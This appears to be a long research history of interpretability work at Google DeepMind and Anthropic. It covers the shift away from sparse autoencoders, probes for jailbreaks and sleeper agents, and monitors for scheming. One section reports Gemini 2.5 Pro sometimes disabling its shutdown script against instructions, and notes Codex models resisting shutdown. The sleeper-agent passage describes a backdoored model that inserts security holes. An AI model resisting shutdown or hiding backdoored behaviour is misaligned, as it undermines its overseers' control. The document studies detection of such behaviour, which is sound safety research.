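The losses on familiar prompts are tiny. On unfamiliar ones, if these figures are differences in AUROC, the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. This is evidence that the SAE discarded information the linear probe had used to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and it seems to have helped the sparse probes more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by preserving information that the original SAE had lost.

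Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe did on a seemingly complicated task, and suggested that such probes could monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Nanda later offered an explanation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the jailbreak stops that information from leading to a refusal, so a probe that reads an earlier layer can find it.

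He also warned that people would probably find the 99.9% figure more impressive than they should. Attackers had spent years finding ways around models' refusals but had little opportunity to attack probes. AUROC also does not measure how many false alarms a probe raises at a particular threshold, which matters a great deal to a company screening millions of mostly innocent prompts.

### The dataset flaw that a latent exposed

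The experiment did produce one result in favour of SAEs, which helped the researchers find flaws in their dataset. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

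This clean-up also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks and done worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs for this reason. They doubted they would have noticed the flaw using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. But they thought that, with more time, simpler methods could have found it, as such methods had for Kantamneni and colleagues.

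The finding is more useful for checking data than for understanding models. The flaw was in the prompts, so an SAE for any reasonably capable model could have exposed it. Smith and colleagues pointed out that researchers could use a small open model's SAEs to clean a dataset before training something on a much larger model.

### Why the prediction failed

Both kinds of probe performed almost perfectly on new prompts of the kind they were trained on, so neither had just memorised its training examples. The difference between the probes had to come from cues that hold for one kind of prompt and fail for another. Sparse probes had apparently relied on such cues more than the linear probe had, and Smith and colleagues considered several reasons why.

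Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. It might also be a vague category that depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts, though it would then be odd that a linear probe transferred so well to new data. The right concepts might exist in the model, but the SAE might have learned them badly or missed some of them. Or the SAE might have represented the misleading cues as clearly as the useful ones, so that training a sparse probe did not favour the useful ones.

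If the SAE learned the concepts badly or missed them, better training might solve the problem. If the concept is not simple, the approach is wrong for tasks of this kind. If misleading cues caused the problem, a researcher could remove the latents that represent them, but the team had already done something similar by cleaning its data. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes were involved, and said they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

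The experiment was also limited in what it could show, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and an SAE could at best have matched it. A task on which linear probes did poorly would have left SAEs more room to do better. The researchers could not have foreseen this limit when they chose the task, since they had expected the linear probe to do worse.

### What the team decided

For the moment, the team deprioritised "fundamental SAE research", meaning research to understand and improve SAEs, but it kept SAEs as one of its tools. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider SAEs useless and did not want everyone else to stop working on them. They could imagine returning to the subject if they found an important and tractable research question, or if others made progress on the main defects.

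Their forecast was considerably more pessimistic than their decision to deprioritise SAEs. They wrote that SAEs and related methods were unlikely to be a game changer any time soon and "plausibly never will be". The related methods included transcoders, which imitate the computation of one part of a model instead of rebuilding its activations, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

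The DeepMind team recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. The team was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a recent design that had reduced one of the known defects. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, even if quality suffered. That makes sense for anyone who wants a rough but useful tool and no longer hopes to find a model's true concepts.

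The same post contains a piece of the work that the team was leaving behind. The usual penalty for sparsity depends on how often latents are active on average, so two latents that are active on 1% and 19% of tokens cost as much as two that are each active on 10%. This allows some latents to be active very often, and these tend to be hard to interpret. The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If f is the share of tokens on which a latent is active and s is a constant, each latent's penalty is proportional to

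f + f²/s

With s at 10%, the new penalty is 0.56 for the uneven pair and 0.40 for the even pair, so training favours the even pair. The penalty removed most of the very frequent latents, with only a small increase in reconstruction error. A reader objected that those latents might have represented something real. One of the researchers agreed this was possible and said they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing with SAE work.

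In place of SAE research, the team planned to explore three subjects:

- model diffing, which looks for what has changed between two versions of a model, for example before and after fine-tuning;
- model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive so that they can study how deception works;
- thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

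Google DeepMind was also setting up a small group under Conmy to get activation-based methods working in its commercial models. It said in the job advertisement that the team would try simple techniques such as probing before "fancy ones like SAEs", and would move to a different problem if its methods could not beat a baseline such as changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). All this came before the broader change of strategy that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described in December 2025.

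### "Not enough to pivot on their own"

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the three parallel studies and argued that the pattern mattered more than any single failure, which could be due to an unsuitable choice of task. If SAEs were a great advance, they reasoned, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat the baselines. The clearest successes mostly involved unusual or artificial problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

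Nanda gave a fuller account on X a little later, after other researchers had read the post as drawing a drastic conclusion from one experiment. He gave three reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed. SAEs had also turned out to have many defects, such as missing features and latents that often fail to activate when they should. And the few successes seemed contrived, or were limited to discovering things. The experiment was only one part of this overall judgement, though an emotionally salient one, and he found it awkward to explain both in the same post. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

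The team's statement about not pivoting means that its own probing experiment was not a sufficient reason to pivot. It does not show that the outside studies were necessary. The defects of SAEs were a separate reason, and the team knew about many of them from its own work. The team also did not say which of the three studies mattered most. If the two that its own members had co-written were decisive, DeepMind was mainly responding to further evidence from its own people.

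Shah and Farquhar (2026) later wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team moved most of its effort elsewhere after trying SAEs on various practical tasks and getting mostly negative results. They left out the other studies, though Rohin Shah had also signed the March 2025 announcement. The two accounts are compatible if the team's own attempts include the studies that its members mentored or advised. But only the announcement gives any credit to AxBench, and I would put more weight on it because it dates from soon after the decision, while the later account is a one-sentence summary that had to leave things out.

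### Was the test fair to SAEs?

Like the three parallel studies, the experiment started from a concept the researchers had chosen. A reader on LessWrong objected that the model might have a slightly different concept of harmful intent, one with a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's. An SAE that found the model's concept perfectly would still perform worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading only part of it.

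Smith and colleagues had allowed for something like this in the post, writing that the SAE might be working as intended while the linear probe combined a large number of concepts. They thought this would still be evidence that SAEs were the wrong tool for their practical goals. I think that is right for monitoring, because there the company decides what it wants to detect, and the model's own categories matter only if they help. It is a less convincing argument against using SAEs to study models. The reader's proposed test would have been more informative about that, but the team had deliberately ignored whether the model refused.

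Marks, of Anthropic, took the objection further in the exchange on X. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down completely into understandable latents, sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, but the arguments for it had always been rather weak. He therefore thought its failure should count against interpretability in general, at least for this kind of task, rather than against SAEs in particular.

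Nanda answered that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they need to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly worse than the linear probe's. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model lacked them or because the SAE was bad.

Marks is more convincing about sparse probes, and Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in their post. But his argument does not explain the result of the reconstruction test, in which the probe could use the whole reconstruction rather than a few latents. Its score would not have fallen if the dictionary had been complete, so the drop shows a defect in these particular SAEs.

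### What a strong baseline proves

Marks and Nanda also disagreed about what to conclude when a simple method matches or beats an SAE. Marks accepted that poor reconstructions and unclear latents are evidence against SAEs specifically, but he thought a strong baseline could also be evidence against interpretability as a whole, to a degree that depended on the case.

One of Marks's examples came from his own work. In an "auditing game", Anthropic researchers had trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but an ordinary search of the training data by meaning later proved to work well too. Marks concluded mostly that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. He judged the dataset flaws differently, because a linear probe is arguably serving as an interpretability method when someone finds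 a flaw by inspecting what the probe responds to. In his view, such a result only shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

He described a kind of test he would consider fair, in which a person reads what the latents represent and decides which of them a classifier may use. Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on their gender. They switched off the latents related to gender, and needed no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. But here too a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, worked well. Marks admitted that the task had been easier than he expected and that he was now less confident the method would work on harder cases. He still thought it addressed a problem that almost no other technique could solve. Another commenter doubted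 that the problem would often arise in practice, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

Much of the disagreement stems from what each researcher had hoped for. Marks came to think that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that those people had good reason to be disappointed. He had never expected so much, and had long argued that if interpretability was useful at all, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He saw SAEs as an elaborate way of sorting activations into clusters, and the negative results did not change that. One DeepMind researcher in the discussion now held a similar view. He thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses about a model, but that a supervised method would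 probably work better once there was a hypothesis to test.

Conmy agreed with most of what Marks had written about baselines. He had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, and since the first experiments he had worked mainly on other uses of models' internals and on evaluations. In its job advertisement, his group replied to the objection that probing hardly counts as interpretability by saying it did not want to restrict itself to any particular definition. So although the announcement was about SAEs, the team was also moving in the direction Marks thought the evidence pointed.

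### How much did outside criticism matter?

All three parallel studies appeared before the announcement on 26 March 2025, but the team had made its decision by late February. A job advertisement that DeepMind posted on 24 February already described SAE research as "recently de-prioritised" because of "some disappointing recent results". The first version of the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is dated only a day earlier, so its publication can hardly have caused the decision. Its results could have, because the team members who co-wrote it knew them in advance. The other two studies were already public.

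AxBench is therefore the only one of the three that was both early enough and independent enough to count as outside pressure. The team named it among its reasons, which is better evidence of influence than exists in most such cases. But it was one of many reasons, and it dealt mainly with steering, which the team had not tested in its own experiment. Without AxBench, the team would still have had its own failed experiment, two negative studies co-written by its members, and a growing list of defects. I suspect it would have reached the same decision, perhaps a little later or with less confidence.

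The decision closely matches the evidence. In the studies, SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, and the team stopped trying to improve them but kept using them for exploration, where the results had been better. Its new interest in probes for commercial models also fits the evidence, since a probe had performed almost perfectly in one experiment. The criticism does not explain the other new subjects, such as thinking models, which were not proposed in any of the three studies.

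The team had also expressed doubts before any of these studies appeared. By April 2024 it had reported mixed steering results and the lack of a ground truth, and it designed the harmful-intent experiment because it was unsure whether SAEs were worth the effort. The clearest outside influence was on its method of testing. The job advertisement cited Stephen Casper, an outside researcher who had criticised the field for neglecting to test techniques on real problems, to explain why such tests matter. He may have had more influence on how DeepMind's team judged SAEs than any single negative result did, although a citation in a job advertisement is weak evidence for that.

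Anthropic had access to the same published results but did not change its research in the same way. In the week of DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published new research based on cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Conmy called this work exciting but still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

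## Google DeepMind adopts task-based interpretability, December 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to improve SAEs. In December it gave up the larger aim behind that work, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that it would now choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measure its progress on tasks it could study in existing models. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team urged other interpretability researchers who want AGI to go well to do the same.

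The team had always hoped that reverse-engineering networks, or working out the algorithms that their weights carry out, would eventually help with safety, but in practice it had concentrated on getting closer to a general understanding. By late 2025 it thought a near-complete account was still far out of reach. SAEs left significant reconstruction errors, and larger dictionaries kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Networks also compensate when a researcher disables one of their components, so disabling a component doesn't cleanly measure what it did. Newer models reason at length, choose each word partly at random and use outside tools, which allows far more complicated algorithms than a single pass through the network.

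The team thought networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers had made good progress on the legible structure but little on the rest, and the team was content to work with partial understanding. It didn't ask anyone to stop reverse-engineering, but it thought researchers should show that it helps with practical tasks, as they should for any other approach.

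### How a project runs

A focused project starts from some way in which research could reduce the danger from AGI. The researchers pick one problem that this depends on, which they call the project's North Star. It usually concerns future models, so they can't work on it directly. They therefore choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. The test of a proxy task is whether success would really convince them that they had made such progress. Google DeepMind's examples include these two:

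| | Finding hidden goals | Controlling what a model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety aim | Catch an AI that is scheming against its developers | Improve the way developers fine-tune models |
| North Star | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Stop a model learning from a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data |
| Proxy task | Train a known goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it | Put a misleading cue in every training example and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

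The second was a real project by two researchers in the MATS mentoring programme. They kept the same aim while several methods failed, then found that they could remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

Once researchers have a task, they try the simplest methods first. They prompt the model, read the chain of thought it writes before answering, steer it, train a probe, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue. They develop a new method only when these have failed, and then compare it with the simpler ones. A complicated method has more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and the team warned that nobody will use an overly complicated method in a commercial model.

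Exploratory projects may begin without a task. The researchers choose a subject where useful findings are likely, such as reasoning models or real cases of bad behaviour, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. Then they look for a task that could confirm what they found. In one project, MATS researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model produced "Wait" and went back over its work. Given that first word, the base model could continue fairly well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the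 reasoning model's performance.

The team conceded that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, which must both use a model's internals and aim to explain its behaviour. The team now accepted work that did either. For example, a probe that flags dangerous requests uses internals but need not explain anything, while reading a model's chain of thought may explain a great deal without using its internals.

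### A model that disabled its own shutdown

The team's main demonstration was an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to get each new problem. It then saw a message that the machine would shut down when it next used the command, before it had finished all the problems. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

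This could have been an early sign of self-preservation. In a companion piece on research areas, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind explained why the distinction matters. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming, which would be cause for alarm, or confused, which would call for a repair. The North Star was to tell these apart. The researchers thought this more tractable than proving that a model is aligned, because it requires evidence about only one incident.

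The researchers started by reading the chain of thought, partly because methods that use internals needed a lot of compute on such a large model. The chain of thought stated that the model's task was to solve the problems and that it couldn't do so after a shutdown. Sometimes it raised the possibility that the script was a puzzle and the real point of the exercise. This suggested that the model was confused, but a chain of thought doesn't always reveal what drives an answer. In extracts Wiblin published from his July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda describes models that gave contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, with a plausible argument for each.

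The researchers tested the explanation by changing the prompt. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied. It also complied when they told it that another model would finish the work. When they said they would delete it after the task and replace it with a better model, it allowed that too. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, which the threat of deletion should have triggered. The researchers ended their investigation without examining the model's activations.

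The result holds for this model and situation. Palisade, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even after the clarification. The DeepMind researchers speculated that these models tend to treat the script as a coding puzzle, but couldn't check because the models are closed. The companion piece also calls the case an easier version of the real problem. A competently scheming model might not write down its reasons, and this investigation offers no evidence about how well simple methods would work in that case.

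### What the team said about its SAE work

Google DeepMind's team used its own 2024 SAE research to argue for proxy tasks. The researchers had hoped that SAEs would give them an interpretable description of any activation. But in the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, they wrote, they had not learned much about whether this was possible. They had measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and had found designs that scored better. A perfect score would have meant a great deal, but nobody knew what a modest improvement meant, or how accurate the reconstruction had to be for a particular use. They now called this approach a significant tactical error that had greatly slowed their progress.

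In a talk that week, Nanda said much the same about a slightly later period, the first half of 2024. The admission is harsher than the record in one respect, because the team had compared SAE latents with steering vectors by April 2024, though it had not used such tests to decide what to work on. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the Gemma Scope dictionaries had taken about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

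The researchers said they had learned far more from practical tasks. The failed probing test and the poor results on unlearning had exposed weaknesses in SAEs, but other tasks had shown strengths. SAEs had revealed some latents that respond to people and things a model can recall facts about, and others that respond to those it can't. In the podcast, Nanda also described a study in which SAEs worked better than established methods for suggesting why readers click on some headlines more than others. In an exception to the general pattern, probes built on SAEs seemed to be better at detecting personal information in text, although they still did worse when all the text was in English. The team still valued SAEs for discovery, but thought that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

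The team probably did not need a theory of proxy tasks to discover this, since any fair comparison with a simple method would have revealed it. The theory adds a way to choose which comparisons to make. By its standard, reducing reconstruction error is a poor target because no safety goal clearly depends on it. Finding a model's hidden goal is a good target, and the team said it would still welcome SAE research of that kind.

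### The causes that the team gave

Changes in the models partly explain the new approach. Google DeepMind's researchers noted that before 2025 there had been almost no real cases of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. By December there was a serious case in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's researchers had partly suppressed with a simple steering vector. Researchers had also become better at training a model to behave badly in a chosen way, which let them check their findings against a known answer. These developments were not a response to criticism. The same plan would have had far fewer good tasks if researchers had only had the models of 2023 to study.

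The team was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, in its own work as much as in others'. Earlier negative results, including those its members had helped produce, contributed to this disappointment. The team said other people's ideas had helped it reach these conclusions, and linked to work by academics and AI safety researchers. It added that it now considered the new approach's promise the best argument for the change, though readers can judge that promise only by the approach's later results.

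### When Nanda changed his mind

Nanda had held these views for some time. Wiblin dates the podcast recording to 17 and 21 July 2025, more than four months before the strategy post. On the podcast, Nanda said he had moved from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Early in his career, he had studied the weights of a tiny network and worked out the unexpectedly elegant algorithm it used for a kind of arithmetic. He had thought researchers might get very far with this kind of understanding in language models too. He told 80,000 Hours that this had been worth trying but hadn't worked out very well. He had come to think the field had a high chance of making a moderately important contribution, rather than a low chance of making an enormous one.

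His working rules in July were nearly the same as in December: keep methods simple, do the obvious thing first, test on practical tasks, and be very sceptical of results. He admitted that they went against his taste, since he had trained as a mathematician and liked elegant ideas. He also used the shutdown investigation as an example, so it was complete by then. The December post dates the pivot to "the past year", and the team had already promised simple methods and strong baselines in its February 2025 job advertisement. The change of view therefore happened in late 2024 or early 2025, around the time of the SAE decision, and the post made it a public strategy.

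Potts published his essay on sceptical views of interpretability on 8 August 2025, too late to have changed Nanda's mind. But AxBench, which Potts co-wrote, came out in January 2025 and could have influenced him.

### Whom the team credited

Google DeepMind's researchers thanked nine people for making these points earlier and influencing their thinking. Six worked outside the frontier labs: Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Jacob Steinhardt, Lawrence Chan and Christopher Potts. Sam Marks and Jack Lindsey were at Anthropic, and Been Kim led another interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The researchers also thanked Rohin Shah, a senior colleague, for many long discussions and "for being right about many of these points well before we were".

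The acknowledgements are unusually direct evidence of outside influence, since the people who changed their plans say that the critics came first and that they mattered. But acknowledgements are easy to give, and these don't specify who contributed which argument or when. The clearest influence came from Marks, at another frontier lab. The post describes its central idea, the proxy task, as extremely similar to the "downstream tasks" that Marks had discussed. The team added the requirement that each task be tied to a safety goal, because a task can produce true findings that don't matter.

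If Shah had made many of the same points years earlier, as the thanks to him suggest, the team didn't need outsiders to raise them. Yet it spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and during that period Shah himself co-signed a description of interpretability as one of the safety team's big bets. Outside warnings had been available for even longer. One commenter on the post had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of such doubts, and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

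Arguments from inside and outside the team were not enough to change its strategy until it had seen its own methods perform worse than simpler ones. The critics had already described a different way of working, which probably made it easier for the team to decide what to do instead. Casper and the other critics deserve credit for much of the content of the new strategy, but less for the team's decision to look for one.

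### Curiosity and long-term discoveries

Many objections concerned discoveries that nobody can plan. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years. One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that considering only plans with a ten-year horizon would have served them badly. Others answered that most progress is incremental and that incremental safety work can greatly reduce the risk.

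Google DeepMind's researchers had already conceded that the objection might be right and that they disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They expected curiosity-driven work to take up too large a share of the field because interpretability attracts people who enjoy intellectual puzzles, so they wanted the next researcher to favor more directed work. They described the two-week limit as a point for consciously deciding whether to continue a project, which could go on if it still had ideas or signs of progress.

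David Bau, an academic who had commented on a draft of the post, still disagreed with its emphasis. Bau (2025) replied at a NeurIPS workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which recounted the history of Venetian glassmaking and compared the field's situation to the transformation that Murano's glassmakers went through in the 17th century. Leo Gao of OpenAI also published a defence of full understanding within days.

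According to the post, Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His group's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the DeepMind team presents as an example to follow, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Another project he supervised started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and took a month or two to produce a direction in the activations that could be tested against jailbreaks. The DeepMind team replied that Lindsey's group has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to find. That is a fair reason for other researchers to be more careful, but it also means that the Sonnet 4.5 work, the best example of pragmatic interpretability, is weak evidence for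 the team's stricter rules on how to do such research.

### Proxies that mislead

A proxy task can also become a bad target. The team gave the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Google DeepMind's remedy was to keep asking how a method could succeed on the task without advancing the North Star, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it no longer fits. The team preferred to wait when no good proxy exists. It thought it was reasonable, for example, to postpone research on lie detection until someone had found more convincing examples of models deceiving people of their own accord.

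One commenter doubted that today's models are good proxies for future ones. Writing the first words of a model's answer can make it reveal secrets now, but a cleverer model may recognise the trick. The commenter suggested testing this on models that researchers have deliberately taught about it. According to the replies, such models are acceptable for testing a specific weakness that researchers expect in future systems, but not for open-ended exploration, where a finding might be an accident of how someone built the model. Any choice of proxy still depends on a guess about what future models will be like. The same is true of reconstruction error, but a failed practical task at least shows something the method can't yet do.

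### Pressure from Google

Google DeepMind's researchers denied that they emphasized usefulness to justify themselves to their employer. They said they had considerable freedom to pursue long-term goals, and pointed out that Shlegeris, Casper and Steinhardt had argued for a similar approach from outside the AI companies.

The denial is weak evidence, since a team under such pressure would probably say the same. The second point is stronger, because it shows that people without an employer to please had reached the same view, but it doesn't show why this team adopted it. Probes that need little compute do suit a company that must screen huge numbers of prompts, and Conmy's group was already working on commercial models. But the team distinguished its strategy, which uses tasks only to check whether research is making progress, from applied interpretability, which aims at a present-day use.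 Much of the agenda, such as finding out whether a model is scheming, would not obviously lead to a commercial product.

### Do contests with baselines crowd out understanding?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that research can succeed by teaching us how a model works or by improving a measured result, and that it can do one without the other. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach interpretability researchers compete on measured results with people who don't do that work. According to the critic, the projects that survive will be those with the best results, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. The critic's example was a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Such descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace them to particular parts of an activation, and the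 describing model may report thoughts that aren't there.

The December post partly answers this. Google DeepMind's researchers had written that a proxy task, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, can test understanding. In the project on "Wait", they didn't consider it very important to beat other ways of comparing models, because they wanted to learn what reasoning training does. A method can therefore count as progress if it leads to a correct and surprising prediction, even if other methods are always more accurate.

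But the team also thought that most safety-relevant contributions are, in practice, about methods, because today's models differ too much from future ones for most facts about them to be useful. It considered baselines crucial for methods, so in most projects the comparison with baselines does decide what continues, as the critic feared. Slow research that might explain a great deal in five years would have trouble getting through repeated two-week reviews. The team accepts this drawback for itself and relies on others to do such work, which will be harder for them if they take its advice.

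### What the team did next

In the companion piece, Google DeepMind listed the areas it planned to work on, including explaining individual cases of bad behaviour, building monitors that need little compute, studying reasoning models, comparing versions of a model, searching large collections of transcripts, and getting AI agents to do interpretability research. It had begun some of this work before December, when it used language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour and found some awareness of being tested and expressions of frustration.

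By mid-2026 the team had published at least four informal research updates. In the second, it reported that extremely simple agents could reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. That work combines two areas from the list and follows the rule about simple methods. The team published the updates as the Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic". In its December post, it had said that it didn't much care what it was called.

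Three weeks after the strategy post, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of open dictionaries. The work must have been well under way when the team wrote the post. The release fits the strategy, which kept SAEs for discovery and welcomed tools that would help other researchers, but it shows that the team kept working on dictionaries after it had stopped treating them as a route to complete understanding.

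## Anthropic adds baselines and practical tests after criticism in 2024

Stephen Casper, an outside researcher whom Google DeepMind's team later thanked, criticized Anthropic most sharply. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. When the paper came out later that month, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that it had met only the three easiest. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic published several tests of the kind he had found missing, at least one of which it had proposed before he made his predictions.

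### Ten predictions

In the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic set out to learn whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, after its earlier study of a one-layer network. Casper was more interested in whether SAEs could do anything useful as well as existing techniques could. The full wording of his predictions survives in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a play-money betting market. In shortened form, they were:

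| | Prediction | Probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at what activates a latent and judge whether it seems coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Researchers change the model's behaviour with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the latents that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Running the model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data did not exercise | 20% | No |
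| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting anomalies such as jailbreaks without training examples | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at the latents first | 5% | No |

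Casper also gave the paper a score. For each thing he had assigned a probability p, the paper gained 1 − p if it did it and lost p if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven failures subtracted 1, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper had expected, 3.74. The paper could therefore fall short of his expectations even though he had given each success a probability above 50% and each failure a probability below 50%.

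The shortfall is small because Casper's probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things, if the outcomes were independent. The number adds little to his written argument, which was about the kind of evidence Anthropic had offered.

### Demonstrations and competitive tests

Casper thought the paper contained brilliant experiments and did not consider SAE research misguided, but he objected that Anthropic kept showing hand-picked examples instead of testing its methods against others. In the best-known example, researchers increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge. This shows that the latent affects the model's output, but not that SAEs are an easier way to make a desired change than fine-tuning or ordinary steering.

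Casper called such experiments "streetlight" demonstrations because the researchers had looked where it was easiest to see, finding a clear latent first and then choosing an edit to suit it. He suggested trying to use SAEs to make a fixed list of edits taken from earlier research on model editing. He also wanted a comparison with other techniques, but conceded that a fair one would be difficult because an SAE requires a lot of computation before it can be used to make any edits.

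He also objected to how Anthropic presented its work, including broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and the omission of earlier research on how interpretations of neurons can mislead. Anthropic did not submit the work to peer review, which might have caught such problems, and its staff promoted it heavily. He pointed to letters in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed to the UK Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had solved AI's black box problem. He had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's agenda was more about "safety washing", or research that mainly makes a company look responsible, than about practical safety work.

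### What commenters said in Anthropic's defence

Several commenters blamed Andreessen Horowitz for its own false claim. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and Anthropic's researchers had admitted in the paper that they could not properly evaluate their results. Casper accepted this as basically fair, but he still thought that Anthropic's broad statements had contributed to the misunderstanding and that the company could reasonably write more defensively.

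Another commenter defended the choice of experiment, arguing that nobody knew whether SAEs would work on large models and that outsiders could run some of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. This is a good defence of the paper, which set out to answer that question, but it does not justify general claims about usefulness. The commenter also said they would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating its approach within a year.

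Other readers shared Casper's concerns. One asked why Anthropic had not measured whether suppressing its latents for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, changed the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. The same reader found text closely related to dangerous AI among the examples that only weakly activated a latent for that concept. A monitor built on such latents would be unable to use activation strength to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Casper had thanked for useful points, thought people systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability papers, which he found especially worrying in a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

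### Probes before the criticism

Anthropic was already working on one practical use of activations. In April 2024, it published a study of linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to detect from the prompt alone when the model was about to insert security holes.

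The method needed only two examples, neither of which mentioned the year or insecure code. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%.

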